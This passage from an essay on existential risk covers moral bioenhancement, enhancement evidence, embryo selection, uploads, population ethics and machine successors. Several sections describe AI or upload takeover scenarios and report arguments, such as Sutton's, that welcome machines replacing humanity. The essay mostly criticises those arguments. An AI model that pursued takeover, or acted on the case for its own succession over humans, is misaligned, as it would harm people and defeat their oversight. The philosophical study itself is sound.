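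The number of people able to kill *everyone* may also be zero, because it would be so hard to reach every isolated group. The calculation fits lesser catastrophes better. Still, it shows why Persson and Savulescu worry about a tiny minority, and why a modest moral improvement would not be enough. If a treatment halved the danger from each of the million people, the yearly chance would fall only from 63 to 39 per cent. To lower it to 1 per cent, the treatment would have to remove about 99 per cent of the danger.

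### Would slowing science be safer?

Scientists would still have to invent moral bioenhancement. In *The perils of failing to enhance*, Fenton argues that this creates a dilemma for Persson and Savulescu, because slowing science to keep weapons from spreading would also slow the search for moral enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese make the same objection in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) adds that cognitive and moral enhancement are hard to separate even as aims, since a person needs certain moral goods to flourish intellectually.

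Fenton also criticises the 2008 paper's comparison of scientific progress to a lottery. Persson and Savulescu described a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain, which they said would be almost crazy to enter. Fenton answers that the gain from progress looks small only to people who already live well, and could be very large for those who face disease, disability or failed harvests.

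That is true, but even a large gain for people now alive might not be worth a real chance of extinction. Fenton argues more convincingly that refusing to enter the lottery is dangerous too. Her example is climate change, which more capable scientists might learn to reverse. But climate change is among the less likely causes of extinction. Engineered disease would be a stronger example, because people will need new vaccines and detectors if someone releases a new pathogen.

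Persson and Savulescu deny that they recommended a halt. They had said only that progress was worse "in one respect", and they want cognitive enhancement to continue, with some of the resulting research directed at moral enhancement. This answers the charge of inconsistency but makes their practical advice much less distinctive. They admit that the techniques will take time to develop, "quite possibly too much time", and the danger they describe would keep growing in the meantime.

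### Reasoning and freedom

Harris thinks education and reasoning are the only moral enhancements that have been proven to work. Racism, for instance, rests partly on false beliefs, which evidence can correct. He credits education, law and public disapproval with greatly reducing it. He also doubts that a drug could remove only bad feelings without also removing some that morality needs, such as a strong aversion to a torturer.

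Persson and Savulescu accept that reasoning helps, but reply that people often fail to do what they know is right. Harris himself calls people "lamentably bad" at acting on what they know. Each side seems right about different dangers. Better reasoning might stop a careless scientist, or a cult member who falsely believes the world must end. It would do little to stop someone who understands what a weapon does and wants to use it.

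Harris's other objection is about freedom. "There is no virtue in doing what you must," he writes, and he hopes he would not give up freedom even to survive. Persson and Savulescu answer with a dilemma. If people can be free even though causes determine their choices, a treatment that more often leads them to do what they think is right does not take away their freedom. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines their choices, no treatment can be fully effective, so people stay free to do wrong. The second half of this answer weakens their case, because a treatment that leaves a few people free to commit mass murder would not remove the danger.

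In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu defend a stricter device, the "God Machine". This imaginary computer predicts people's decisions and prevents the most atrocious ones. They argue that people would keep extensive freedom and that protecting victims justifies taking away the rest. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris asks whether anything that stops people from choosing to be good can count as a moral enhancement. That question hardly matters for avoiding extinction. The practical problem is who would control the machine, since the ability to veto anyone's decisions would give its owner even more power than Bostrom's worldwide surveillance.

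### Who would take the treatment?

Even a safe and effective treatment would have to reach the people who pose the danger. Suppose that 90 per cent of the million people in the example take it and become harmless. If those who refuse are no more dangerous than the rest, the yearly chance of catastrophe falls from 63 to about 10 per cent. If they account for half of the original danger, it falls only to 39 per cent, and if they account for all of it, it stays at 63 per cent.

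In 2008, Persson and Savulescu concluded that moral enhancement should be compulsory, "like education or fluoride in the water", because those who most need it are least likely to want it. Gibson reports in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020) that they have since moved away from that position. The philosopher Vojin Rakić objects that compulsion would itself be a kind of Ultimate Harm because it would destroy something essential to human life. He would encourage people to take the treatment but leave the choice to them.

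Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, doubts that enough people would volunteer, and finds no agreement among scholars even about what would count as a moral improvement. For a compulsory programme, governments would have to agree on what counts and impose the treatment on their own leaders, generals and weapons scientists. Andersson (2014) sums up the difficulty in the title of an essay, *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*. If people are too selfish and short-sighted to deal with climate change, the same faults may stop them from paying for a worldwide programme of moral treatment.

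Gibson proposes that enhancement could work without universal uptake. When enough people are immune to a disease, it stops spreading, which also makes people without immunity safer. If bad behaviour spreads from person to person too, enhancing enough people might stop it spreading. In the simplest model of infection, a behaviour that each person passes on to three others would die out once two-thirds of people resisted it. This could work against a violent movement that has to recruit, but it would be much less useful against a lone attacker, who needs no followers and may have no contact with anyone who could influence him.

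*Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* argues that strengthening moral feelings would reduce the threat from some kinds of malicious people and increase it from others. A callous murderer might become gentler if he felt more compassion, but someone who wants to end all suffering by ending all life might become more determined.

### What drugs and brain stimulation have done

The evidence that biology can change moral behaviour comes mostly from small laboratory experiments. For years the most promising drug was oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave it to men as a nasal spray before a game in which they could entrust money to a stranger. Of the 29 men who received oxytocin, 13 handed over the maximum, compared with 6 of the 29 who received a placebo.

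Other researchers struggled to repeat the result. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* describes a 2015 review that counted six failed replications. The paper also describes a large 2020 study, run partly by the original paper's senior author, which found that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed". Another well-known experiment measured trust by whether people sealed an envelope containing their private information. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015), in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, tried twice to repeat its result, with 95 and 61 participants, and failed both times.

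Oxytocin may still make some people more trusting. *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, by Vogt, Bengart and colleagues, reports that the hormone increased trusting behaviour by roughly 15 per cent in a study of 359 unusually distrustful men. The group registered its plan in advance, so this is much better evidence than the 2005 experiment. But a lack of trust is not what makes potential mass murderers dangerous, and they might find it easier to deceive a more trusting guard.

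Drugs that affect serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, are more directly relevant to whether people harm others. In 2015 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers a single dose of either citalopram, an antidepressant, or a placebo, and asked how much money they would give up to spare a stranger painful electric shocks. Those who took citalopram gave up about 73 pence per shock, compared with 44 pence for those who took the placebo. The difference is large, but it comes from one experiment with healthy people who already cared about the stranger.

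Researchers have also passed weak electric currents through volunteers' scalps to make parts of the brain more or less active. Yuan, Tolomeo and colleagues (2021), in *tDCS effect on prosocial behavior*, combined 29 such studies of sharing, trust, honesty and empathy. Current meant to excite the brain increased helpful behaviour by 0.27 standard deviations, or 0.16 in a simpler analysis. With the larger effect, the average person who received the current would behave more helpfully than about 61 per cent of those given a sham treatment (50 per cent would mean no effect). Current meant to inhibit the brain reduced helpful behaviour by 0.19 standard deviations, which fell just short of statistical significance.

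These effects come from single sessions on healthy adults, and they vary widely. In one study, the same stimulation greatly increased one measure of cooperation and greatly reduced another. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* warns that people who become more empathetic may treat their own group better and retaliate more harshly against outsiders.

Some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory that medication can reduce crime comes from a 2012 study by Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues. They studied more than 25,000 Swedish patients with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and found that men committed about a third fewer crimes while taking medication than while not taking it. The medication probably works partly by reducing impulsiveness. But an attack with a new virus would take years of patient planning, so better self-control could help the attacker whom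 moral enhancement is supposed to stop.

### Would cleverer people manage the danger better?

Harris and Fenton both hope that more intelligent people would find solutions faster than they created dangers. Some evidence supports this. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) grouped volunteers by intelligence test scores and had them play a repeated game in which each player gained by cheating once but lost if cheating became the norm. The groups were equally cooperative at first, but cooperation then became almost universal among the high scorers and declined among the low scorers. Rival states also deal with each other repeatedly, so more intelligent leaders might be better at keeping an arms treaty.

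Intelligence protects less against other failures. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reported in 2013 that intelligent people are about as prone as anyone else to judge evidence in favour of what they already believe. Greater intelligence also would not change the incentives that lead countries to spend too little on safety.

Intelligence can also help people who want to kill. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, recruited trained chemists and physicians. It had also tried to spread anthrax but failed, largely because of technical mistakes that more skilled people might have avoided.

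Twentieth-century history is only a rough test, but it shows no sign that a general rise in ability makes people safe. Scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many rich countries, a larger gain than embryo selection is likely to bring soon. In the same century, people built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and then dismantled most of them. Researchers disagree about how much of the rise in scores was a real gain in intelligence, and nobody knows how people with lower scores would have behaved.

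Existing drugs would not produce a comparable rise. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues combined trials on healthy adults and found average improvements of 0.21 standard deviations for methylphenidate and 0.12 for modafinil, two stimulants that students sometimes take to study. In a 2023 experiment, 40 volunteers given such drugs worked harder on difficult puzzles but did them less well.

### Embryo selection

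Genetic selection could have a larger and more lasting effect. Doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body, read each embryo's DNA, and score each embryo by adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

The expected gain in IQ points over an embryo chosen at random is roughly

15 × √(*v*/2) × *m*.

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, *v* is the share of the variation among people that the score explains, and *m* is how far the best embryo is likely to be above the embryos' average, in standard deviations. For ten embryos, *m* is about 1.54. The formula divides *v* by two because siblings differ less in their genes than strangers do.

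Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated a gain of about 11.5 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos and 18.8 from choosing among a hundred. Those estimates assume a genetic score that explains half of the variation in IQ, which no one has yet produced. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) used the scores then available and expected a gain of only about 2.5 points. They also studied 28 large families with grown children and found that the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them.

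Scores have improved since then. *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was telling customers to expect a gain of more than six points from choosing among ten embryos. By the formula, that gain would require a score that explains about 13 per cent of the variation. Real gains may be smaller, because some of a score's apparent accuracy reflects the homes people grew up in, and because the chosen embryo does not always lead to a birth.

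Even a gain of 6.5 IQ points would change a country slowly. About 95,000 babies conceived by in vitro fertilisation were born in the United States in 2023. If they resembled other children, about 130 would eventually score above 145. If all their parents had selected embryos and gained 6.5 points, about 490 would. But nearly 5,000 of all American babies born that year would score that high anyway, so the selection would raise the national total by only about 7 per cent.

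Repeated selection could achieve much more. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryos, combine them to make new embryos, and select again without waiting for anyone to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom thought that five rounds might add as many as 65 IQ points, and ten rounds as many as 130. Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has produced a healthy child this way. The largest estimates are also very uncertain because they describe people far more intelligent than anyone psychologists have tested.

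A child conceived with today's methods would be born in 2027 and turn 25 in 2052. In the December 2024 survey, AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, when that child would be 15. That date is very uncertain, but recent progress in AI has been faster than many forecasters expected. Embryo selection will therefore probably come too late to help with the first very powerful AI systems, unless progress slows or governments hold it back.

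### Enhancing people to make AI safe

Some people who fear AI want to use that delay deliberately. Since 2023 Yudkowsky has combined his call for a halt with support for making some people much more intelligent. He thinks researchers may get only one chance to give a superintelligence safe goals, so they must recognise their mistakes before they build it. In his view, today's researchers are not good enough at that. He and Soares repeated the suggestion in their 2025 book.

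In December 2023 two pseudonymous writers on the website LessWrong, GeneSmith and kman, proposed editing genes in the brains of adults, which would be faster because adults have already grown up. Doctors would have to make hundreds of accurate changes in a large share of a person's brain cells, which nobody knows how to do. Many of the gene variants may also act mainly while the brain is forming, so changing them later might achieve little. In 2024 the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen compared a wide range of methods, including brain implants, and thought genetic changes made before birth were the most promising.

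The case for these proposals is reasonable if AI development halts for decades. AI might also take longer than its builders expect, and then people would regret not having started. But the case depends mainly on the halt. Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days between some steps, and it would have to be at least a hundred times longer for a child born next year to grow up and join a laboratory.

Enhanced people also might not work on safety. AI companies would compete to hire them, and their skills could be used to make systems more powerful as well as safer. If most of them chose to build more capable systems, the programme could shorten the time left for safety research. Persson and Savulescu raise the same worry about cognitive enhancement of the whole population.

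### Brain implants and uploads

Electronic devices might enhance adults directly. Elon Musk's company Neuralink put its first implant into a human patient in January 2024, which let him move a cursor by thought. In 2023 another team used implants to turn a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute. Both are impressive treatments, but most people already speak at about 150 words a minute, and neither device improves reasoning. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that healthy people could get most of the same benefits from a screen and keyboard, without the risks of surgery.

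Uploading could have much larger effects but is much further away. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring map also leaves out much of what a simulation would need, such as how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience. What scientists learn from working on uploading might help engineers build AI before anyone could simulate a person.

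If uploading did come first, a single upload could take over, an outcome Bostrom classed as a shriek. The first upload would have an advantage because software is easier to improve than a brain. The upload could run faster, use more computing power or simplify its own design. At a thousand times normal speed, it would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. With that lead, it could invent weapons or other technologies that nobody could match.

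An upload of a human mind would begin with that person's memories and values, so people would know more about it than about an unfamiliar machine. They could choose someone with a long record of kindness and restraint. But that person would never have held such power before, and each change to the mind might alter its values as well as its abilities. Uploading many people at once, with none far ahead of the others, would make it harder for any one to take over. But it would also create the competition among minds that copy themselves quickly, which Bostrom feared would slowly destroy the things people value.

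## What extinction would destroy, and whether successors count as survival

If uploads or machine minds competed until nothing people value was left, the winners would still be intelligent and originally from Earth, so in one sense intelligent life would have survived. Whether that should count as survival depends on what makes extinction bad, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Parfit's three outcomes

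In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He guessed that most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. The New York Review of Books traces the modern field of population ethics to the same book. The field asks how to act when our choices affect who will exist.

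Parfit thought that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so nearly all of human history could still lie ahead.

If only deaths count, most people's answer is right. In a world of 8 billion, the first war kills 7.92 billion people, and killing the survivors adds 80 million. But killing the survivors also prevents all later births, which would number about 130 trillion if humanity would otherwise have recovered and lasted another million years at today's birth rate.

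This reasoning assumes that the survivors would recover. Let *r* be the chance that they do, and *F* the number of future lives that would follow recovery. The war that kills 99 per cent then ends 7.92 billion lives and prevents, on average, (1 − *r*)*F* future ones. Killing the survivors ends another 80 million lives and prevents, on average, another *rF*. When *F* is very large, killing the survivors is the greater loss only if *r* is above about one half. Someone who thinks civilisation would probably never recover from such a war would therefore attribute most of the loss to the first 99 per cent of deaths.

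But Parfit's answer doesn't require a future of millions of years. If every century carried the one-in-six risk Ord gives for the next hundred years, humanity would last about six more centuries on average. At today's birth rate, about 78 billion people would be born in that time, roughly ten times as many as the war kills.

In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, the philosopher Beckstead asks whether it matters that people exist in the future, and whether each further period of flourishing adds less value than the last. If it does, a very long future is worth much less than it would be if every period added equal value. Extinction soon would still be a great loss, because it would remove the early periods, which would add the most.

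### Lost lives, living people and unfinished work

*High risk, low reward*, a paper that questions how much reducing existential risk is worth, lists things that only the death of everyone would end. They include future lives, humanity's unfinished projects, every nation, culture and family, and all art and science. A person can care about some of these losses and not others.

The appeal to future lives fits best with total utilitarianism, but many people find it hard to believe that adding a happy person makes the world better. A couple who decide against having a child who would have been happy don't seem to have harmed anyone. In the 1970s the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this position with the slogan that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. This is close to a person-affecting view, on which killing the last 80 million people is terrible mainly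 because of what it does to those 80 million.

But living people also care about what happens after their deaths. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine living a normal life but knowing that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after they died. He also considered a world where everyone has become infertile. He thought many people in these situations would lose interest in much of what they do, since there is little point in starting decades of cancer research if there will be no patients to benefit. If he is right, extinction can harm people without shortening anyone's life. This harm depends on people knowing that extinction is coming, so an unexpected disaster would not cause it.

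Person-affecting views also have trouble with miserable lives. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who would feel nothing but agony, even though that child would not otherwise exist. If future misery is a reason not to create someone, it is hard to explain why future happiness is no reason to create them. Some philosophers accept this asymmetry, but any long future will contain some miserable lives. If happy lives cannot make up for them, the asymmetry becomes an argument for extinction.

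Johann Frick's "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017) considers the idea that humanity has final value (it is valuable for its own sake) and that the right response is to keep it going. Someone who loves a language wants people to go on speaking it, but need not want as many speakers as possible. This approach doesn't count lives, and it can explain why losing the last survivors is especially bad without implying that people should have as many children as they can. However, it gives little help in deciding how much present suffering people should accept to prevent extinction.

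Others, including Jonathan Bennett, have stressed that extinction would leave humanity's projects unfinished. Mathematics and the search for a just society have occupied many generations, and each generation relied on later ones to continue the work. This explains part of the loss, but a war that killed 99 per cent of people would also wreck many projects. And the argument would no longer apply if humanity finished its projects.

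### Could extinction be better than survival?

Negative utilitarians hold that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, and the strictest hold that only suffering matters. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that a ruler who could kill everyone instantly and painlessly would then have a duty to do it. Smart meant this as an objection, and most philosophers have taken it as one.

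The transhumanist David Pearce is a negative utilitarian, but he wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life while keeping that life in existence. His reasons are partly practical. No one has a painless way to kill everyone, an attempt would cause enormous suffering and might fail, and wild animals would go on suffering with nobody left to help them. These are good reasons for a negative utilitarian to oppose extinction in the real world, but they would not apply to Smart's ruler, so anyone who finds his conclusion monstrous has to reject the strict theory. More moderate versions, which give suffering extra weight but also value happiness, need not lead to it.

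The antinatalist David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he reasons that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. He would like humanity to die out by ceasing to have children, and does not defend killing people. Even a peaceful end would be hard on the last generation, who would grow old with nobody younger to produce food or nurse them.

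Bostrom acknowledged that his idea of a "bang" assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. If it were worse, he wrote, everyone deciding to stop reproducing would not be a disaster. He considered such a decision very unlikely, but said it would be an existential disaster if people made it by mistake.

### What people say when asked

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then judged whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third.

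The main experiment randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question. One version replaced people with zebras, and another had the catastrophe make people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants that survivors could have a long future. A fourth described a future without war, crime or sadness, in which people are much happier than today. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

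The table shows the percentage who thought the difference between 80 and 100 per cent was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80 per cent.

| Version | British | American | Oxford students | Committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no reminder | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
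| People die, reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| People die, survivors' descendants have a very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people's first reaction. Schubert and colleagues think people sympathise with the victims and neglect the long term. The higher figures for zebras and for sterility support the first part of this explanation, though among Americans the effect of sterility was small enough to be due to chance.

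The large effect of describing a very good future is harder to explain. Participants who read that description were also told that humanity *would* recover after losing 80 per cent of its people, whereas those who read the reminder were told only that recovery was possible. Some participants may have changed their answer because of that promise. The percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including a third of the students who saw the basic version.

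The answers also don't show that people accept total utilitarianism. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, the average answer to whether an extra happy person makes the world better was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint. People who want humanity to have a splendid future may value humanity itself, as Frick suggests, without thinking that more people are always better.

Later work supports the more basic finding that most people think extinction would be bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed two groups of Americans and one of Chinese participants. In each group, between 66 and 70 per cent said that extinction in the next hundred years would be bad, and fewer than 10 per cent said it would be good. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all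 human progress and a duty to protect future generations. These studies did not repeat Parfit's comparison, and Caviola also worked on the 2019 study, so they do not independently check its result.

People can think extinction is bad without wanting to put its prevention first. When Americans ranked eight social goals, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another survey, the median American thought the chance of extinction this century would need to be 30 per cent for it to become society's highest priority. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them the same question about a threat to a city of a million people. That lowered the median chance they required for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, presumably because the comparison made the size of the loss clearer.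 But it did not change how highly they ranked preventing extinction against other goals.

### Which survivors would be enough?

All of these arguments are harder to apply if humans disappear but something else carries on. In *Human Extinction* (2023), Émile Torres distinguishes the disappearance of our species from its disappearance without a successor. Torres also separates *going* extinct from *being* extinct. A person might object only to the deaths and suffering in going extinct, or might also regret the absence of people afterwards.

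Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", but one of his examples shows that intelligence is not enough for survival. He counts a superintelligence that kills everyone among the ways intelligent life could go extinct, even though the superintelligence would be intelligent, would come from Earth and might last for billions of years. This outcome is a disaster only if survival also requires something worth preserving, or if killing everyone is a disaster regardless of what remains.

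Posthuman descendants could replace humans without a single early death. Parents might choose small genetic changes, and adults might add devices to their brains, until after many generations nobody belonged to *Homo sapiens*. Palaeontologists use the term pseudoextinction for a similar process in nature, in which a species evolves into another and its lineage continues. If each generation freely chose the changes and lived well, there would be no victims, and their descendants could continue humanity's projects. The human species would still be gone, which would be a loss for people who value it for its own sake.

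People might not remain free to refuse enhancement. According to a review essay in The New Atlantis, those who refused could expect little consideration from the enhanced. The essay also finds a tension in how enthusiasts argue for going beyond humanity. They begin with treatments for disabled and sick people, which assumes a norm of health, but that norm could also justify refusing changes that go beyond it. This is a reason not to treat every enhancement as another cure, but someone can want both health and abilities that no healthy person has.

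Uploading raises a more serious problem. If uploads merely behave like the people they replace, everyone who uploads dies, and nobody can tell from the uploads' behaviour. Humanity could go extinct this way while every upload reported that the procedure had worked.

### Machine heirs

The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed artificial successors in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to inherit human culture and develop it free of biological limits. They would work for people for a time, after which people would "silently fade away" like ageing parents whose children had left home. Moravec also described how a person might join the machines by uploading, so he did not think everyone had to be left behind.

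This view now has supporters in the technology industry. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that, at a party in 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. It also describes the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who thinks the goal of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor" to humanity. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a critic of such ideas, told a reporter that the few people who hold them are very influential.

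Richard Sutton, who helped develop the method of training machines by reward, gave a more detailed argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

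Sutton concludes that AI, or humans enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed people as they are today. He considers this a great transition in the history of the universe, from living things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to minds that are designed. He takes the same position in his abstract for a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, and asks people to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

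The argument does not support so strong a conclusion. Governments cannot agree on how the world should be run, but they might still agree to forbid one technology, at least for a time. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between intelligence and power also counts against the fourth step. Even if succession were inevitable, it might still be bad, in the same way that being killed is bad even though everyone dies eventually.

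Sutton accepts that some successions would turn out badly. He suggested that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring, but Patel replied that kinship would be little comfort, since the Nazis were human too. Patel also compared Sutton's openness to change with supporting a revolution in tsarist Russia before knowing what kind of revolution it would be. He thought people should at least try to give AIs good values, as parents do with children. Sutton answered that people do not agree on universal values and should not feel entitled to control the distant future. He also said that change should be voluntary, but that condition is harder to meet than he seems to recognise, because hardly anyone has agreed to be replaced.

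*Who Are Your "Descendants"?* tries to make the comparison with children literal. The essay argues that, in the general theory of evolution, a thing's descendants are any later things that inherit its features and tend to spread them. It counts AIs as our descendants because they learn from human culture, and it says that evolved creatures tend to indulge even descendants very different from themselves. But the essay admits that a pebble kicked into other pebbles also has descendants in this sense, which suggests that the definition has little to do with love or duty. A reader replied that people care about particular humans and about humanity in general, but rarely about descendants as such. The essay also says that the descendants most worth indulging are those that do the least harm to others, and machines that killed everyone's children would clearly fail that condition.

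### Replacement by force

In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres separates people who welcome machine replacement from pessimists and radical environmentalists, who want no more creatures like us, but says both groups favour human extinction. Torres has also complained that many people who say they want to prevent human extinction would be satisfied if posthumans or machines replaced our species. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses "humanity" to include its successors without saying so.

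The simplest objection to a violent takeover is that it would be mass murder. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, even if the five would live happily. Likewise, a machine civilisation full of art and joy would still have had no right to kill the people who were there before. This objection does not depend on whether machines can be conscious, and a person can accept it without thinking that humans matter more than other minds.

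A total utilitarian has a harder time objecting to replacement than someone who believes that people have a right not to be killed. If extinction is terrible because of the future lives lost, a successor's many more happy lives could outweigh the deaths of everyone alive, and Parfit's comparison can become an argument *for* replacement. A utilitarian can reply that nobody could be confident enough of the successor's happiness to take such a risk, but that reply would fail if people became confident, whereas the objection based on rights would still hold.

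The objection does not apply to a succession in which people freely stop having children and leave the world to machines. *Why I am not a successionist* opposes even a better-off successor out of loyalty, preferring that our actual descendants settle other planets, even if they did so more slowly and with less total well-being than machines would achieve. Such partiality is normal within families, where parents do not exchange their child for a happier one. It is harder to defend if it means denying existing, conscious machines a share of the future. The essay does accept that trying to build a worthy successor would be worthwhile if human extinction were nearly certain.

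Machines could also take power without people dying out. *Against Against Handover* distinguishes a takeover that kills people or overrides their interests from a decision to put well-designed AIs in charge for people's benefit. It warns that once AI replaces workers and soldiers, a few rulers could seize power without needing anyone's cooperation, and it suggests that AI might guard against this. It treats government as a service, like rubbish collection, that machines might one day provide better than people do. Such an arrangement would not be extinction, but unlike a bad rubbish collector, a government far more capable than people might be impossible for them to dismiss.

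### Success with nobody to enjoy it

A succession could fail through an evolutionary "whimper" even if nobody was murdered and the successors began with good values. In an appendix to his 2002 paper, Bostrom used "hobbyists" for those who spend some of their resources on activities that don't help them compete. Suppose hobbyists and pure competitors start with equal resources, the competitors grow by 10 per cent a year, and the hobbyists, who also spend money on music and play, grow by 9 per cent. After a hundred years the hobbyists would hold about 29 per cent of all resources, and after five hundred only about 1 per cent.

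The hobbyists would still be far richer than when they started. Bostrom therefore distinguishes losing a share of the total from losing what one has. If property rights were secure everywhere, the hobbyists could survive as a small and comfortable minority. The future might still count as a whimper, though, if competitors with nothing of value in their lives owned nearly everything else. Without secure rights, the competitors could take what the hobbyists had and drive them to extinction. Bostrom thought such rights would be difficult to enforce across cosmic distances.

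He also found little comfort in the fact that evolution on Earth has produced human beings. Because of the selection effect he warned about, this one success is weak evidence of where evolution usually leads. Play presumably survived among humans and other primates because it was useful, but the activities useful to future minds may not be ones people would value, and those minds may not be conscious at all.

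Competition would not necessarily eliminate a value such as the love of music. A far-sighted mind could put music off, grow as fast as its rivals and enjoy it once the competition is over. But Bostrom also mentions a scenario in which colonists burn up the resources of space in a race to send out more colonists, which might leave little to enjoy at the end. A mind that can redesign itself might also remove its love of music early on to avoid falling behind. Competition might preserve consciousness if intelligence requires it, but nobody knows whether it does.

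An unconscious civilisation could look successful from the outside, curing diseases in the bodies it used, building cities and sending ships to other stars. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared such a place to "a Disneyland without children". Intelligence, growth and survival are therefore poor tests of whether a successor has preserved what matters. If what matters is well-being, the successor must include someone who can feel it. A strict negative utilitarian would have no objection to a civilisation that feels nothing, which is another reason to doubt strict negative utilitarianism.

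Consciousness is not enough either, since conscious minds could live in misery or want only to make copies of themselves. *Should The Future Be Human?* is therefore more willing to accept AIs as successors if they are also clearly distinct individuals rather than a single hive mind, and if they have art, philosophy and curiosity. Some science would arise whatever a machine wanted, because even one that wanted only paperclips would study physics to make them better. Music might not arise, so it would be better evidence that the successors shared some human values.

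Even if humanity's successors made music, that would not settle whether they were conscious, because a system trained on human writing can compose songs and describe feelings whether or not it feels anything. The same essay notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and that existing AIs have nothing like them, but scientists do not know whether other kinds of mind need brain waves. People who wrongly deny that machines are conscious may treat them cruelly, but later generations could discover the mistake and stop. There may be nobody left to discover the mistake if people wrongly decide that machines are conscious and let them replace humanity.

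## What delay costs and what haste risks

Most people now alive will die of old age unless someone learns to prevent it, so anyone who cares about them may have reason to hurry the development of technology that could extend their lives. But if the same technology could also kill everyone, anyone who cares about later generations has reason to be careful with it, because those generations might never exist.

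In the Transhumanist FAQ, Bostrom argues that people are not "disposable", so it would be wrong to let existing people die unnecessarily and replace them with better ones. He counts 150,000 deaths a day and concludes that delaying life extension by one week "equals one million avoidable premature deaths".

### A million lives a week

The multiplication is right, since 150,000 deaths a day is 1.05 million a week. Bostrom now uses 170,000 a day, or about 1.2 million a week. But a treatment for ageing would not prevent all of these deaths. IEET's *What would be the benefits of life extension?* attributes about 100,000 of the 150,000 daily deaths to ageing, and Bostrom gives the same two-thirds share in a talk transcribed in Hopenglish's *A philosophical quest for our biggest problems*. On the FAQ's figures, delaying a complete cure for ageing by a week would therefore result in about 700,000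 deaths.

Even that number is right only if the delay changes when patients receive the treatment. If a laboratory loses a week but the drug then waits three years for a factory, the lost week may make no difference to patients. The FAQ adds that access will lag behind invention, which Bostrom sees as a further reason to hurry. But the lag barely changes the number of lives lost to a delay in invention. If a treatment takes twenty years to reach everyone, inventing it a week later means each person gets it a week later.

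The number is also right only if the treatment works. If the chance of success is one in two, the expected loss is half as large. Each death counted as avoided would only be postponed, perhaps by ten years or perhaps by centuries.

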